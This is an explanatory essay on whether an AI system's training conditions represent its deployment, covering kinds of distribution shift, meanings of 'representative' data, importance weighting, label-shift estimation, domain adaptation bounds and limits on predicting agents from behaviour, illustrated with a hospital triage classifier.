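# Whether an AI system's training environment is representative of the situations it meets in deployment

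## What it means for training conditions to be typical of deployment

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or practice, and people then use it on cases it did not meet in training. How well it handles them depends partly on how closely its training conditions resemble the conditions of its use. Statisticians have worked for centuries on a version of this problem, the question of when part of a population can represent the whole. Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, describes how Willem Kersseboom, an eighteenth-century Dutch statistician, made life tables for well-to-do people, applied them to everyone, and saw no difficulty in drawing conclusions about other countries from Dutch figures. Developers generalise in the same way when they put a simulator-trained driving system into traffic, or offer the whole public a chatbot trained on one sort of conversation.

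In an invented but ordinary case, a triage classifier uses what a nurse records when a patient arrives at a hospital (age, pulse, temperature, blood pressure, main complaint) to predict whether the patient needs a doctor at once. Its developers train it on the records of one large hospital in one city. Ten hospitals in several cities, including that one, then start using it.

A setting is a kind of situation in which people train or use a system, such as one of these hospitals, a simulator or a type of conversation. The training distribution is how often each kind of input or setting occurs in training. The deployment population is all the situations the system will meet in use, each counted as often as it occurs. Here, it is every arrival at all ten hospitals for as long as they use the classifier. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment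 population.

Training and deployment can differ in how often situations occur or in which situations occur at all. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that occur in it, however rarely. If the first hospital has no children's department and the other nine do, feverish infants are in the support of the deployment distribution but not in that of the training distribution. Developers can sometimes correct wrong proportions by reweighting the old records, but reweighting can't add cases that the records lack.

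### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the arrival record and y for the right answer, urgent or not urgent. The joint probability P(x, y) is the share of patients who have that record and that answer, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of records among arriving patients, and P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with a given record is urgent. P(y) is the overall share of urgent patients, and P(x | y) is the mix of records among urgent patients and among non-urgent patients.

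In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A hospital in a retirement town sees more eighty-year-olds, but an eighty-year-old with given readings is as likely to be urgent there as in the first city. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A suburban hospital receives far fewer emergencies, but they look the same as emergencies elsewhere. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, and not merely because P(y) has changed. Suppose one hospital follows a guideline that makes any fever during chemotherapy urgent, while doctors at the first hospital let such patients wait if their blood pressure was normal. The correct answer for two identical records can then differ between the hospitals.

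Label shift changes P(y | x) as well as P(y). Suppose 80% of urgent patients and 10% of non-urgent patients are breathless at both hospitals. At the first hospital, 100 of every 1,000 arrivals are urgent, so 80 urgent and 90 non-urgent patients arrive breathless, and a breathless patient has a 47% chance of being urgent. At the suburban hospital, only 20 in 1,000 are urgent, so 16 urgent and 98 non-urgent patients arrive breathless, and the chance falls to 14%. The diseases and the guidelines are the same at both hospitals, and the new probability can be calculated exactly with Bayes' theorem once the new share of urgent patients is known. A developer who mistook this for covariate shift would assume that P(y | x) had not changed, keep the 47% estimate, and overstate the risk more than threefold.

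*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, offers a rule of thumb for choosing between the two assumptions. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Triage fits neither neatly, because age helps cause illness, illness causes fever, and the nurse records both age and fever. The chapter also gives a deliberately absurd example in which the correct labels for cat and dog pictures are swapped. The pictures would look the same as before, so the inputs alone could not reveal the change. Similarly, arrival records from a new hospital can show a different mix of patients, but without the right answers attached, they cannot rule out concept shift.

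### Several meanings of "representative"

Developers who want to say that training matched deployment usually call their data "representative". The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller thought the word troublesome enough to write three papers about it in 1979, covering non-scientific writing, the sciences outside statistics, and statistics. They added a fourth in 1980 on the history of the idea. Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, describe the series as tracing how probability sampling grew out of an ill-defined notion.

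Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the meanings of "representative sample" that Kruskal and Mosteller found. The term may mean a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. It may mean a sample that includes at least one member of every relevant group, in any proportion, or one selected without favouring or excluding any kind of case. Some writers mean a typical or ideal individual, and some use the term as a placeholder for a sampling method that they describe later. Others use it only to praise the data, without giving reasons.

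Miniature, coverage and absence of selection are the meanings of "representative" that people most easily confuse, and the early history of surveys shows how they differ. Anders Kiaer, the first director of Statistics Norway, presented his "representative method" in 1895. By Bethlehem's account, he picked 13 of Norway's 61 cities and 109 of its 498 municipalities to match the country's mix of sizes, main industries and regions, and he told enumerators to visit well-to-do and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones. He was using judgement to build a miniature of the country. Arthur Bowley, a London professor, argued for random selection with an equal chance for everyone, which also let him calculate how far an estimate might be off. The two methods coexisted until 1934, when Jerzy Neyman used Italian census data to show that a hand-picked miniature could give poor estimates.

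The same separation appears in datasets that the triage developers might gather for their ten hospitals:

| Dataset | Miniature of the ten hospitals' patients | Coverage of every kind of case | Absence of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 visits, drawn at random from all ten | Roughly | Fails for rare kinds | Yes |
| 200 visits for each of 20 complaints | No | Yes, for those 20 | No, rare complaints get a better chance |
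| Visits that staff pick until ages and sexes match | On age and sex only | Uncertain | No |
| One year's visits to the first hospital, complete | Only if the hospitals are alike | Only for kinds that come there | No, nine hospitals had no chance of entry |

A random sample can miss rare conditions. A condition that occurs in one visit out of 2,000 has a 78% chance of being absent from 500 random visits (0.9995 to the power of 500). The developers could collect such cases on purpose, but those cases would then be more common in the sample than in deployment.

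The measures that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest for the two ideas also conflict. For a miniature, they suggest a distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For coverage, they suggest a measure of diversity such as Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i in the sample. Entropy is highest when all groups are equally large. If 5% of patients are urgent, a true miniature has an entropy of about 0.20 (in natural logarithms) and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of zero from the population. A dataset that is half urgent has the maximum entropy of 0.69, but its distance from the population is 0.45.

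Most builders of datasets seem to want coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a dedicated track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage, 41 to absence of selection and 15 to a miniature, with some appealing to more than one. Ten merely asserted that their data were representative, including one that described passages from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Coverage is a sensible aim for training, since a system can hardly learn about cases it never meets. But forecasting an error rate also requires knowing how often those cases will turn up, and coverage gives no information about that.

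More recent work has not settled the vocabulary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI data, defines representativeness as how far a dataset reflects the diversity, distributional characteristics and structure of the target population. It then measures variety, size, granularity and class balance. A dataset can be varied, large and finely grained and still have proportions that differ from the target population's. Even judging coverage requires a list of the kinds to cover, and these lists differ. A taxonomy by Zhao and colleagues, reported in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), separates diversity of content, place, domain, people in the data and annotators.

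A sample also cannot match the population in every respect at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and a modest dataset has no examples of many of them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress of all humanity and cannot settle whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Someone has to decide which attributes matter. For the classifier, it is reasonable to choose those that bear on urgency or on the classifier's mistakes, though the developers may not know all of them in advance.

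Neyman avoided this problem by applying "representative" to the sampling method rather than to the sample, as Chasalow and Levy point out. If every patient has a known chance of selection, statisticians can calculate how far off an estimate is likely to be, even for attributes that nobody thought to check. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) claims that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. This is true for anyone who tries to do so by comparing a finished dataset with the population. Random sampling doesn't require that comparison, but it does require access to the whole population, and most of a deployment population lies in the future. The developers can draw at random from last year's arrivals at all ten hospitals, but not from next year's.

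Selection can affect which cases have known answers, as well as which cases enter the data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system: an employer sees later job performance mainly for the applicants it hired. Similarly, a hospital learns what happened to the patients it admitted but often loses track of those it sent home. Its records may then include every patient who arrived but lack the right answer for many of them.

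### The choice of what to count

Suppose the first hospital has 100,000 visits a year and each of the other nine has 10,000. The first hospital's records then cover 53% of the deployment population if we count visits, but 10% if we count hospitals.

The choice also changes the score. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of visits at the first hospital and 80% at each of the others. Its accuracy is then 87.9% averaged over visits and 81.5% averaged over hospitals. A health ministry that wants to know how many errors the system will make needs the per-visit figure, while a hospital director deciding whether to buy the system learns more from the per-hospital figure. Averaging over patients gives yet another figure, because a per-visit average counts someone who comes in every month twelve times a year.

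Survey designers met this problem early and found a neat solution for one version of it. Bethlehem describes a two-stage design, from a theory of 1943, that Statistics Netherlands still used for its household surveys when he wrote. The office draws municipalities with a chance proportional to their number of inhabitants, and then the same number of people in each. If it draws m municipalities and n people in each, from a country of N people, then somebody in a municipality of size Nⱼ enters the sample with probability

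m · (Nⱼ / N) · (n / Nⱼ) = m · n / N

The size of the municipality cancels out, so every inhabitant has the same chance of being selected. If the office had given each municipality an equal chance, a resident of a town of 2,000 would have been fifty times as likely to take part as a resident of a city of 100,000. An evaluation that takes 100 records from each of ten hospitals likewise gives records from smaller hospitals a greater chance of being included, often without anyone having decided that it should.

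Some errors also do more harm than others. If one visit in 100 is for a life-threatening condition, and the classifier is right on 60% of those visits and 99% of the rest, it is right on 98.6% of visits overall. If a mistake about a life-threatening case counts a hundred times as much as any other mistake, the score drops to 79.4%. The weight of a hundred is a value judgement that can't be derived from data. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish how well the evidence supports an inference from what happens if an institution relies on it, and a weighted score blends the two. It seems wise to report the unweighted rates beside any weighted score, so that readers can recalculate it with a different weight.

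### Why a held-out test set cannot settle the question

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train the system on the rest and measure its errors on the part they set aside. This held-out test set is a good check on whether the system has merely memorised its examples. However, it comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it shares that data's peculiarities. Mukundan and colleagues note that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both parts. A system that relies on the artefact will then pass the test.

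Dive into Deep Learning describes two cases in which the training data did not represent deployment. A company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. In the second case, a start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking habits. Any test set held out from those samples would have confirmed the result, because it would also have contained sick older men and healthy students. Healthy older men, whom the blood test most needed to recognise, were outside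 the support of the training distribution.

A larger test set does not help, because it only estimates the same quantity more precisely. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, concludes that even perfect representativeness within one population gives no information about performance in another. That is too strong if there are grounds for believing that the two populations are related, for instance by covariate shift with shared support. Without such grounds it is right, and the triage example shows how little can then be inferred about performance in the second population.

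The overall error rate in deployment is the sum, over settings, of each setting's share times the error rate there. The held-out test measures the error rate at only one hospital, which has 53% of the visits. Its 5% error rate contributes 2.6 percentage points to the total, and the other nine hospitals could add between 0 and 47.4 points. So even a perfectly conducted held-out test with unlimited records leaves the error rate per visit anywhere between 2.6% and 50%. If each hospital counts equally, the range is 0.5% to 90.5%. Nobody expects the extremes, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how closely the other hospitals resemble the first, and the held-out test provides no evidence for that assumption.

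## What can be proved about a system moved to a different population

A test result from one population supports a forecast for another only if something stays the same between them. If developers know what stays the same, they can sometimes calculate the new error rate exactly, without any labelled cases from the new population. Otherwise, theorems place broad restrictions on what anyone can infer.

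### Importance weighting

Suppose the triage records are either easy cases, such as a young man with a cut hand, or hard ones, such as an old woman who feels vaguely unwell. Easy cases make up 90% of the records from the first hospital but only half of those in deployment. The classifier is wrong on 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. A held-out test at the first hospital measures an error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, while the error in deployment is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

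Importance weighting gets from the first figure to the second. Write err(x) for the chance that the classifier is wrong about a patient with record x. The deployment error is the average of err(x) over the deployment population:

deployment error = Σ p_deploy(x) · err(x)

Under covariate shift, err(x) is the same in both populations. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x) changes nothing, and gives

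deployment error = Σ p_train(x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] · err(x)

The system's expected error in deployment is the average over the training distribution of w(x) · err(x), where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) is the importance weight. The developers can estimate this average from their old test records. The division is valid only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_deploy(x) is, a condition called shared support.

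In the example, an easy case has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted test error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which matches the error on the deployment mix. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that the system learns as though it had met the deployment mix. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits that proposal to Shimodaira (2000).

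The correction costs precision. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 1,000 test records, 900 easy and 100 hard, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. This is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that every record is equally noisy, but results on hard cases vary most and also have the largest weights. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, the same as about 240 records drawn from the deployment population would give.

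The effective sample size falls quickly as hard records become rarer in the training data. If only 1% of the 1,000 records are hard, each has a weight of 50 and the effective sample size is 40. If only one record is hard, its weight is 500, the effective sample size is 4, and the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the classifier was right about that patient.

If the test set contains no hard cases, their weight becomes 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. The measured error is 2%, and no reweighting of the easy records changes it. The error on hard cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the deployment error could be anything from 1% to 51%, and all of these values fit the test data equally well. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that predicting well in a new population is impossible without further assumptions, because the two populations might not share support.

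Real records aren't marked "easy" or "hard", so developers have to estimate the weights. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a record a probability r of being new, the record's weight is r / (1 − r). This method needs only unlabelled records from the new hospitals, but the weights become extreme when the populations differ a lot, because the second classifier can then easily tell the records apart.

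A violation of the covariate shift assumption also produces no warning. If new guidelines raise the error on easy cases to 12% at the new hospitals, the true deployment error is 16%, but the weighted estimate is still 11%.

### Estimating label shift without new labels

Lipton and colleagues begin with a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which come from patients with pneumonia. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Something has changed, but the true rate may not be 5%, because the predictor makes mistakes and its training reflected a much lower rate. If the disease looks the same and has only become more common, the developers can work out the true rate from the predictor's known error rates.

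In the triage example, suppose the classifier flags 90% of urgent patients and 5% of non-urgent patients at the first hospital, where the right answers are available. Under label shift, the same two rates hold at the suburban hospital. If a share q of its patients are urgent, the classifier will flag a share

0.90 · q + 0.05 · (1 − q)

of all arrivals. The hospital can count the flags without knowing who is really urgent. If it counts 6.7%, then q = (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. Anyone who took the flag rate itself for the share of urgent patients would have overstated it more than threefold.

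With more than two classes the calculation uses a confusion matrix, C, which holds the share of training cases for each pair of predicted and true class. Write μ for the shares of the predictions in deployment. The weights, one for each true class, are then

w = C⁻¹ μ

At the suburban hospital, the weight is 0.2 for urgent patients and 1.09 for the others. These weights give an expected error rate of 5.1% (10% of the 2% of patients who are urgent, plus 5% of the 98% who are not). The rate was 5.5% at the first hospital, where 10% of patients were urgent. Although the error rate is almost the same, a flag is now weaker evidence of urgency, as breathlessness was in the earlier example.

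Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in deployment also occurs in training and that the matrix C has an inverse. With two classes, an inverse exists whenever the classifier flags urgent and non-urgent patients at different rates. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, although a poor one makes the estimate noisy. If the suburban hospital counts flags among 1,000 arrivals, the standard error of q is about 0.9 percentage points. With a classifier that flags 15% of urgent patients and 5% of the others, the standard error would be about 7 points, too large for the estimate to be useful when the true value is 2%.

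Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sources of noise. With high probability, and with enough labelled cases,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, n the number of labelled training cases, m the number of unlabelled deployment cases, k the number of classes and c a constant. The quantity σ falls to zero as the classifier loses its ability to separate the classes. The squared weights appear here as they do in the effective sample size, so a large shift again makes the estimate less precise. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives: a version that penalises weights far from 1, and a maximum likelihood method that uses the predictor's probabilities. The basic idea is older than machine learning's interest in it. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned of an antecedent in epidemiology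 from 1966.

The method can fail if the assumption about appearances is false. Suppose 5% of the suburban patients are urgent, but they come in earlier and with milder symptoms, so the classifier flags only 39% of them. It would again flag 6.7% of arrivals (0.05 × 39% + 0.95 × 5%). Because the flag rate is the same in both cases, the method would still return 2%, even though the true share is 5% and the classifier is missing most urgent patients.

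### The domain adaptation bound

Importance weighting and the confusion matrix each require developers to know which kind of shift they face. A bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues set out in 2010 makes no such demand. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) treats it at length. For any classifier h from a chosen class H of possible classifiers,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d(train, deploy) + λ

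"Training error" here means the error over the whole training population, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence d measures how different the training and deployment inputs are by how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on each. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rate in training and its rate in deployment. In the easy-and-hard example, two classifiers that agree on every easy case and disagree on every hard one would disagree on 10% of cases in training and 50% in deployment. If H contains such a pair, half of d is 40 percentage points.

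The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in H can achieve. The classifier that achieves it is called h*. The term λ is low if some classifier in H is accurate on both populations, whether or not the developers have found it.

The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong on a deployment case, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's deployment error is at most h*'s deployment error plus their disagreement in deployment. That disagreement is at most their disagreement in training plus half of d, by the definition of d. In training, h and h* can disagree only on cases where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s training and deployment errors. *Model Transferability With Responsive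 Decision Subjects* (2021), a study of people who change their behaviour in response to a classifier, uses the same lemmas.

The bound holds very generally, but it is loose as a result. In the example, the training error is 3.8% and half of d is 40%. Even if λ were zero, the bound would guarantee only that the deployment error is below 43.8%, while the actual error is 11%. A large upper limit means that the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but the classifier may still do well. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore goes too far when it interprets a closely related bound as meaning that larger values of d and λ make a classifier generalise less well.

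Developers can estimate the training error from labelled records and d from unlabelled ones. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a classifier trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart usually gives a workable approximation to d. Nobody can measure λ without labels from deployment, because it includes the deployment error of h*. Many researchers assume that λ is small.

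λ can be large even when the inputs match. Suppose two hospitals receive the same mix of patients, but their guidelines conflict for 3% of arrival records, such as those of chemotherapy patients with a fever. The divergence is zero, but any single rule must be wrong about each of those records at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 3%. If the guidelines conflicted for 30% of records, the divergence would still be zero, but λ would be at least 30%.

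Attempts to shrink d can also increase λ. A popular family of methods trains a neural network to represent the inputs so that a second network cannot predict which population they came from. Suppose 10% of patients are urgent in one hospital and 2% in the other. If the method gives the represented inputs identical distributions in both hospitals, it does so by discarding information about who is urgent. Any rule that uses these representations then flags the same share of patients in both places, so its error rates in the two hospitals must add up to at least 8%.

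This seems to happen in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best achievable joint error, λ, was much higher on features from such a network than on those from an ordinary pre-trained one. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) also warns that these algorithms change λ as they modify the distributions. A small measured divergence is therefore weak evidence of a good match, especially if someone has optimised the system to make it small.

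### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The conflicting guidelines also show why no method can reliably estimate the error rate without labels. In one possible version of a new hospital, doctors follow the first hospital's guidelines and the classifier is wrong on 5% of patients. In another, they follow the conflicting guidelines and it is wrong on 8%. The arrival records, the classifier's answers and its stated confidence are the same in both versions. Any procedure that uses only these data must return the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 1.5 percentage points in at least one of them. If every correct label were reversed in the second version, as in the example of the swapped cat and dog labels, the error rates would be 5% and 95%, and the estimate would be off by at least 45 points in at least one version.

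This argument applies to any estimator, however many unlabelled records it uses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a more general bound that combines measures of the change in inputs and the change in right answers, and offers estimators for both. By the same argument, estimating the change in right answers still requires labelled deployment cases or an assumption in their place.

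Engineers have tried to estimate a system's accuracy without labels by using its confidence. The simplest method uses average confidence as the estimate, so a radar detector that is on average 90% sure of its answers is estimated to be 90% accurate. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that this tends to overestimate performance when radar clutter changes, because detectors remain confident about echoes that they misclassify. Another method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the validation error, then uses the share of deployment cases below the same threshold as the estimated deployment error. This works only if the relation between confidence and error still holds in deployment.

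Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's output probabilities with the frequencies of the true labels in the training set. They report better estimates than rival methods give on measured radar data. But their method assumes that each class is as common in the new population as in the training set. If targets become rarer and the detector still recognises every one, its outputs will depart from the training frequencies, and the method will wrongly indicate that the detector has got worse. Label shift estimation instead assumes that the detector's error rates within each class are fixed, so it attributes the change in outputs to a change in class frequencies. The same outputs can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and only labels from the new population can show which is correct.

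A small number of labels from the new population is enough for a useful estimate of the error rate, under any kind of shift. If doctors establish the right answer for 100 patients drawn at random from the new hospitals, the developers can estimate an error rate of around 10% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Developers can test a classifier, which answers each case separately, by running it on new inputs. It is harder to predict what an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, will do in an environment that nobody can set up beforehand. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind study how well an observer could predict this from complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour in a known environment. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent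 chooses whatever maximises its expected success according to an internal causal model, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the known environment, a property they call grounding. They also assume that the observer knows those effects and what counts as success.

A medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, illustrates the problem. In the training environment, 40 of every 100 patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of them, and treatment 0 works for 20. The other 60 have blood pressure at level 0, and each treatment works for 20 of them. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60 patients in 100 and treatment 0 for 40, so the AI chooses treatment 1.

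Someone now deploys the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The 40 patients who were at that level anyway should respond as before. But nobody has observed how the other 60 respond at level 1, so the AI's internal model could predict any response for them. According to that model, treatment 1 might work for between 40 and 100 of the 100 patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

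Bellot and colleagues give two models that produce identical records in training. Under the first, treatment 1 would work for 80 patients in 100 with the second drug, and treatment 0 for 20. Under the second, treatment 1 would work for 40 and treatment 0 for 80. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. Watching the AI for longer in the training environment would not show which model it has.

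Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision when an intervention fixes some variables at known values. The condition depends heavily on how common those values were in training. With the same success rates as in the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had blood pressure at level 1 without the drug. Below that share, some internal model always fits all the data and favours treatment 0. This is the problem of support again, but here it affects the prediction of a choice rather than an error rate.

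Other theorems cover cases where more or less is known. If the agent is grounded in several environments, each with a different intervention, the limits become narrower. If the observer and the agent know only that the process behind some variable has changed, but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, and the difference between two options could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Some information about the new population helps a little. If 90% of patients in an older population have blood pressure at level 1, the lower limit for treatment 1's advantage rises to −55 points, but the upper limit is still +100, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

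Real systems are less orderly than the theorems assume, and weaker assumptions mostly widen the range. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the lower limit in the original example falls from −40 to −55 points. If the agent pursues a proxy that indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where treatment really works, the limit is −64. If the relation between the proxy and real success is unknown, behaviour in training gives no information about which treatment the agent will choose.

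These limits are worst cases over every internal model that fits the data, including some very contrived ones. An observer who thinks that systems usually learn simple regularities could reasonably make a sharper prediction. Bellot and colleagues leave room for this by showing that knowledge of the causal structure narrows the limits. But that knowledge has to come from something other than the system's behaviour, such as an inspection of its internals or the way its developers built it. Their theorems rule out a guarantee based only on good behaviour in the training environment.

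### Why the best training mix may differ from the deployment mix

It is natural to conclude that developers should make training as similar to deployment as they can. For the mix of cases, this is often wrong. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, imagine a student preparing for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Both subjects are equally hard and equally familiar, and the student's error in each falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the time spent on it. If the student spends a share s of the time on European history, the expected error is proportional to

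0.9 / s + 0.1 / (1 − s)

Setting s = 0.9 to match the exam gives 2. The minimum is 1.6, which is 20% lower, at s = 0.75. The tenth hour on a neglected subject helps more than the ninetieth hour on a familiar one, which partly makes up for the neglected subject's smaller number of questions on the exam. If the error falls as 1/n^α, the best share for each subject is proportional to its share of the exam raised to the power 1/(α + 1), which always moves the mix towards equality.

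Medvedev and colleagues argue that some mismatch between training and test data is almost always better, since exact matching is optimal only for special mixes or when training has no effect. They tested this on a language model with about 50 million parameters, which had to apply 10 to 50 simple functions in a row. The functions came from a set of 100,000, in which a few were common and most were rare. When 30% of the training data was replaced with exercises on single functions, all equally frequent, the model reached the same accuracy with about 40% as much data. Those exercises were also shorter and simpler than the test problems, so the changed frequencies may not account for the whole gain.

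The best mix also depends on how much training the developers can afford. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, analyses a learner that masters a situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. An extra example of a situation is useful only if the situation will come up in deployment and the learner has not met it yet. Novikov works through a case with four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of deployment:

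| Training examples | Best training shares | Mastered with deployment mix | Mastered with equal shares | Mastered with best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

"Mastered" is the expected share of deployment cases that the learner can handle. With two examples, the best mix leaves out the two rarest situations. With twenty, the best mix is close to equal shares, because the learner has almost certainly met the common situations already.

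Novikov's advice to drop rare situations when the budget is small needs care because his learner cannot generalise from one situation to another and his criterion counts every deployment case equally. If a mistake in the rarest situation did ten times as much harm as a mistake in any other, that situation would warrant as large a share of training as the most common one.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), a paper on choosing data for language models, proves that training on the deployment mix is optimal if, within each domain, the average loss is the same in training as in the target population. This seems to conflict with *Shift is Good* because the two results rest on different assumptions about data. The proof assumes a model fitted to the true average loss of each domain, as if data were unlimited, so the mix only determines how the model trades one domain off against another. In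 the exam example, the student is short of time, so the mix determines how much the student learns about each subject. Developers with plenty of data for every kind of case are closer to the situation in the proof, and those with little data on rare cases are closer to the student's.

There are other reasons, besides unequal learning curves, to train on a mix that differs from the deployment mix. For a form of linear regression with many variables, *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) shows that samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than the same number of target samples, if the shifted distribution puts more weight on directions that the target data rarely cover. If it puts less weight on those directions, far more shifted samples are needed. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that a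 learner restricted to efficient methods can learn some classes of functions under one training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

These results are about what to train on, and they all measure success on the deployment mix. A test set still needs that mix, or weights that restore it. If the history student studies in the best proportions, 75/25, and then takes a practice exam with the same split, the practice exam will overstate the error on the real exam by 25%.

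## What one observed case shows about how common its kind is

To make a test set match the mix of situations in deployment, developers need to know how common each kind is. Sometimes they have only one example. Suppose the developers of the triage classifier want to sell it to several thousand more hospitals, and they learn that one of these hospitals treats any fever during chemotherapy as urgent, contrary to the guideline behind their training data. Whether this suggests that many hospitals do the same depends on how the developers learned of it.

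### Bayes' rule with the selection written in

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that either 90% of the hospitals follow the stricter guideline ("common") or 1% do ("rare"). Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after a case has been seen:

P(common | seen) / P(rare | seen) = [P(common) / P(rare)] · [P(seen | common) / P(seen | rare)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which express what the developers believed beforehand. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the observation favours one hypothesis over the other. "Seen" has to cover the whole process by which the case reached the developers. The mere existence of such a hospital favours neither hypothesis, since both imply it.

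If the developers telephoned one hospital at random, their chance of reaching one with the stricter guideline was 0.9 under the hypothesis that the guideline is common and 0.01 under the hypothesis that it is rare. The Bayes factor is 90, so even odds become 90 to 1 in favor of the guideline being common. If they instead read about the hospital in a journal that looks for conflicting guidelines and prints an example of every conflict, they were certain to see a case under either hypothesis. The Bayes factor is then 1, so they have learned nothing about how common the guideline is.

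Often nobody knows which of these stories is true. If there is an even chance that someone picked the hospital for its guideline, regardless of how rare such hospitals are, the Bayes factor is

(0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.9) / (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.01) = 0.95 / 0.505 ≈ 1.9

The same calculation works for any other chance of deliberate selection:

| Chance that someone picked the case regardless of frequency | Bayes factor | Probability of "common", starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
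|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 45 | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 89% | 48% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65% | 17% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

If the guideline is rare, it appears in only one in a hundred random calls. Even a 1% chance that someone deliberately chose a call containing it roughly doubles the probability of seeing it, which cuts the Bayes factor in favor of the guideline being common to about half.

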